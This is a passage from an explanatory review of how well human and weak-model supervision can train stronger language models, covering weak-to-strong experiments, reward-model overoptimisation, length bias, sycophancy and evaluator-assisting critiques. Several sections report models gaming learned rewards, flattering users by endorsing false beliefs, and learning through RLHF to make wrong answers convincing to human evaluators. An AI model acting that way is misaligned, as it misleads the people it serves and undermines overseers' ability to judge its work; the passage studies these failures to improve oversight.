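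Other results are similarly mixed. According to *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), pairs from two weak reasoning models improved a student about as much as pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. But *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that data from one pair of search agents lowered a student's score on multi-step questions by 1.3 points. Geng and colleagues found that a larger gap in quality helped only up to about half a point on a five-point scale, and that pairs in which a 72-billion-parameter model beat one with 32 or 14 billion made the student worse. They suspect that training on these pairs suppressed good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than the student's own.

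### From easy problems to hard ones

People who cannot judge the hardest work may still judge easier examples reliably. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested whether judgement learned on easy problems carries over to hard ones. They used competition mathematics with five levels of difficulty, with solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. They trained a reward model on the easy levels to judge each step of a solution, then used it to score a policy's attempts at problems of every level.

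The table shows the percentage of test problems solved by models with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on easy problems | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| SFT on all levels | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, easy answers only | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, with the reward model on all questions | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

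The last model also beat an earlier one that had trained on all levels and scored 33.0. But most of its gain over SFT came on the easy problems. The test has about 262 hard problems, and accuracy on them rose from 14.9 to 16.0 per cent, which amounts to three more correct answers. With different training data, it rose from 12.2 to 14.9 per cent, or about seven more correct answers. When an online form of DPO also used the hard questions, accuracy on them fell from 16.0 to 10.7 per cent.

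The reward model was more useful for choosing among many attempts. Its advantage over a majority vote grew with problem difficulty. In programming, using a reward model trained on introductory problems to pick the best of 16 programs raised a 34-billion-parameter model's solve rate on interview-level problems from 6.0 to 10.7 per cent. The reward model's judgement therefore transferred to harder problems better than the policy's skill did, as expected from the generation-verification gap.

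More recent work on training policies directly is less encouraging. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) finds that training on easy data does not consistently improve performance on hard data, and that transfer is best between similar levels of difficulty. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning on hard problems also helps with easy ones, but that training on easy problems does not help with hard ones. Both results suggest a limit to how far a reward model can transfer from easy to hard problems, though neither rules out one that transfers well.

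### How the stand-ins differ from people

The recovery rates in these experiments may be too optimistic, because a small model's mistakes differ from a person's. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, since they learn from human text. Human errors could be easier for such a model to copy than a small model's errors were for GPT-4, and it might give the answer its annotators expect instead of its own better one.

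Pretraining also made the tasks easier. GPT-4 had read many human discussions of questions like those in the tests, so the weak labels only had to bring out ability that people had already demonstrated in writing. No such text exists for abilities beyond the human level. In a small check with images, Burns and colleagues used the early image classifier AlexNet to supervise a model pretrained without labels. That model still did much better than AlexNet.

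The supervisors also usually worked on familiar material. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) notes that people overseeing a very capable model may face unfamiliar as well as complex material, which would make their supervision weaker than the standard design assumes.

The gains are also far from superhuman. Training on weak pairs improved Llama by 0.6 points on benchmarks that people wrote, and the Tülu student matched the level of the usual recipe. Geng and colleagues suggest that pairs of human-level answers might one day train a model beyond human level, but they did not test this. Burns and colleagues propose a more direct check, in which eight- or nine-year-old children would supervise the strongest models on questions that adults can mark.

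## Where human judgement sets the limit

Unlike the experiments with weak supervisors, ordinary annotation has no answer key. A model can therefore earn annotators' approval by writing better answers or by writing answers whose faults they miss, and the preference rate doesn't show which happened.

The reward model may mispredict the annotators' choices, and the annotators may themselves choose the wrong answer. Researchers have measured the reward model's errors more precisely, but the annotators' errors matter more for judging whether a model has surpassed people.

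### Over-optimising a reward model

Stiennon and colleagues, whose summarisation models beat Reddit users, also trained several policies, each with a different KL penalty, against an earlier version of their reward model. Annotators compared the results with the Reddit users' summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, annotators liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their reward model scores rose.

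The same thing happened sooner and at a lower quality when the team optimised ROUGE, a word-overlap score. ROUGE matched annotators' preferences in about 57 per cent of comparisons between SFT summaries, but in only about 50 per cent of comparisons between summaries from the feedback-trained model.

Measuring such curves with people is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels, and the policy was optimised against one of the smaller models. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in the gold score closely follows

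$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ describes the initial improvement and $b$ how quickly it wears off. Both depend on the optimisation method and on the smaller reward model's size and data.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so one can read the formula in numbers of samples. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ it gives:

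| Samples per prompt | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4 | 0 |

The first 16 samples bring most of the benefit, and past about 150 the chosen answers get worse. The gain peaks at $a^2/4b$ when $d = a/2b$, so halving $b$ doubles the maximum gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000.

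Random noise in the scores cannot by itself explain the decline in quality. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any gain in score is then a real gain in quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. A decline requires errors that grow as the policy moves into unfamiliar text. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better because they always were in its training data.

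A larger policy did not over-optimise more. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting policy. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and did not lead to better answers at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may depend on their training settings.

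Overoptimization can still occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

### More comparisons help slowly

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold score each reached with up to 8,192 samples. The peak gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

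If the gain were exactly proportional to this quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by about 40 per cent, and doubling the gain would take about 130 billion comparisons. For the smallest reward model, growth with $\log M$ fitted almost as well, but growth with $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ did not. The trend held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit of this form for any method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons. They assume that each answer's quality is unrelated to the quality of the others, but a real reward model can apply what it learns from one answer to another. They also assume that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the answers' quality, so the proof doesn't cover comparisons chosen in response to earlier results.

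In all this work, the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not capture the possibility that annotators choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

### What annotators reward besides quality

A preference for length is the best-studied bias. When annotators improved a summary by shortening it, Stiennon and colleagues' reward model scored the improved version higher only 63 per cent of the time, while other people preferred it 76 per cent of the time. The reward model favoured longer summaries more strongly than the people it learned from did.

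In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's gain in reward comes from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three datasets and compared answers of similar length from before and after reinforcement learning. On WebGPT's questions, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2 per cent of the gain in reward remained among answers of similar length. The share that remained was 27 per cent for a dialogue dataset and 53 per cent for technical questions.

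"A Long Way to Go" replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 56 per cent of the time on WebGPT's questions and 64 per cent on dialogue. They preferred ordinary RLHF to the SFT model 58 and 63 per cent of the time, respectively.

Extra words alone cannot account for this. On WebGPT's questions, the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48 per cent of comparisons, although these answers were longer than those from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by adding detail. The judges were language models, which may have their own bias towards length.

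Length explains less of the result for Reddit summaries. It accounted for about a third of the gap between the feedback-trained and SFT models.

Annotators can also mistake confidence for accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make models answer cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample more carefully. The crowdworkers underestimated the number of factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers.

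In another test, one group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of answers while a second group marked ten kinds of error. Refusals lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. People also preferred the models' outputs to the human-written references, including professional summaries. Because factual errors affected the ratings much less than refusals did, this preference may not mean that the models outperformed the human writers.

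Llama 2, which was trained with extensive RLHF, was more assertive than other models of the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in many ways besides their use of RLHF.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic preference dataset, using GPT-4 to label the pairs for 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer annotators chose. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

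They also collected 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that corrected the misconception and a persuasive one that endorsed it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. For the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher 45 per cent of the time.

A further test separates writing a true answer from recognising one. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception and kept the one with the highest score. When the Claude 2 reward model did the scoring, about 75 per cent of the chosen answers to the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. With an ideal scorer that always ranked truthful answers highest, the figure was about 25 per cent. For roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the model had written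 a truthful answer but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

Optimisation did not always increase sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling with the same reward model reduced some forms of it in an ordinary model, while other forms grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so pretraining and SFT probably contributed.

Later models still have the problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites 2025 experiments in which simple statements of opinion led models from seven families to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7 per cent of the time on average. It also cites work in which people trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased, so users' ratings are a poor way to detect the problem.

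However, not all annotators favour answers that wrongly agree with users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far answers agreed with users and whether the users' claims were valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often annotators preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

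| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by users | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable because the user was right. But a reward model trained mostly on examples where the user is right could learn to reward agreement even when the user is wrong. The difference between the datasets in the last column suggests that the limit set by human judgement depends on who the annotators are and what developers ask of them.

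### How a slight bias becomes a habit

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when optimisation makes a bias worse. RLHF increases agreement with a user's false belief if its weighting factor, $e^{r/\beta}$, is larger on average for answers that agree than for answers that correct the user.

Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula gives that answer a reward lead of $\log(0.55/0.45) = 0.2$. If all agreeing answers have this lead and $\beta = 0.05$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.2/0.05}$, or about 55. A model that endorsed the belief in 20 per cent of its answers before training would do so in 93 per cent after it. With a stronger penalty, $\beta = 0.5$, the figure would be 27 per cent.

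The mechanism that makes rare good answers common can therefore do the same for answers that annotators wrongly prefer, even if only slightly. Strong optimisation can make corrections less common even when their average reward is higher, if a few agreeing answers score extremely well. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

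### When evaluators approve more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people's judgement directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program.

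For the questions, one reward model was trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and another on general Chatbot Arena votes. There was too little human data for programming, so programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest available tests, which imitated how the evaluators checked code.

The team recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

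| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

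Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF.

### A win over people's attention

These error rates suggest how a model could beat human writers without being more accurate. Suppose a demonstrator and a model are each right 60 per cent of the time. Judges accept every right answer, but also 41 per cent of the demonstrator's wrong answers and 65 per cent of the model's, the rates in the table's first column. They choose the answer that seems right, and toss a coin if both or neither do. The demonstrator then seems right 76 per cent of the time and the model 86 per cent, so the model's win rate is

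$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.86 - 0.76}{2} = 0.55$$

This is close to the 56 per cent of comparisons in which evaluators preferred WebGPT's answers to those of its demonstrators. They may still have preferred WebGPT's answers for being clearer or better supported, but a margin of this size can occur without any gain in accuracy.

The Reddit result is harder to explain this way. Under the same assumptions, a 65 per cent win rate would require judges to miss the model's errors 75 percentage points more often than they miss the Reddit users' errors, which is unlikely with such short posts.

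In Wen and colleagues' question task, the correct answers came from people who had worked in groups of three to five without a time limit. The evaluators' mistakes therefore reflect what one person can judge in three minutes, which is below the limit of human judgement. Researchers could test whether a model's advantage over human writers is real by giving some judges much more time. The advantage should persist under closer reading if it is real, and shrink if it came from overlooked errors.

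### Fresh comparisons and corrections for known biases

Developers can collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. If the policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an additional gain of

$$b\,d \log k$$

With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, one round of reinforcement learning peaks at $d = 4.5$ with a gain of 1.8. Splitting the same distance into two rounds would give a total gain of 3.0, and four rounds would give 4.3. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation but that the gains shrink each round.

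Fresh comparisons also corrected most exploitation in the Atari experiments, where annotators could see that the agent was playing badly. Such comparisons help less when annotators cannot see the fault. If people approve a false but convincing answer in the first round, they will probably approve it again in the second.

Developers can also try to remove the effect of length. Singhal and colleagues rescaled the rewards during training on WebGPT's questions, which reduced the average answer from 230 to 128 tokens. Simulated judges rated these answers almost as highly as the longer ones. When the team instead balanced the comparisons so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing, apparently because most of what it had learned from those comparisons was length.

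*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length correction does not prevent over-optimisation in DPO-like methods either, and may make it worse. A policy can still exploit shortcuts other than length.

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep RLHF from increasing agreement with false beliefs. This requires knowing when the user is wrong, since agreement is often appropriate. Sharma and colleagues found a simpler partial remedy, which was to add a user's request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation given to the reward model. The reward model then selected more truthful answers, so its ordinary scores evidently did not fully use the information it had about truth.

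### Helping annotators find errors

Other methods try to improve human judgement. In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained language models to write critiques that help people find flaws in a text. McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). In debate, a related method, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them.

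Critiques could help because checking a specific objection takes less time than searching a whole answer for mistakes. In the example above, the model's advantage would disappear if critiques led judges to accept 41 per cent of its wrong answers instead of 65 per cent. But a critic can invent faults, and one trained on people's approval might learn to write persuasive critiques instead of accurate ones.

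The best way to test aids for human evaluators is on errors that already mislead people. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most work on assisting evaluators had not done this, although Saunders and colleagues had tested their critiques on subtle, misleading errors.

### Rewards that a machine can check

When a program can check the answer, training does not have to rely on annotators noticing mistakes. Wen and colleagues also ran the same kind of training with rewards for actual correctness. This time correctness improved, and the models' wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

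An automatic check can also be too weak. The programming reward that failed was automatic, but it used only two simple tests per program, while the full check used 34 on average. Shapira and colleagues point out that a bias in a reward meant to track correctness is a specification error that developers can fix. A bias in a reward learned from preferences, however, may accurately reflect what people chose.

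Many tasks, such as giving advice or writing an essay, cannot be fully checked automatically. The clearest superhuman results of 2026 are in mathematics, where answers can be checked, so they do not show what a model can learn from human preferences alone.
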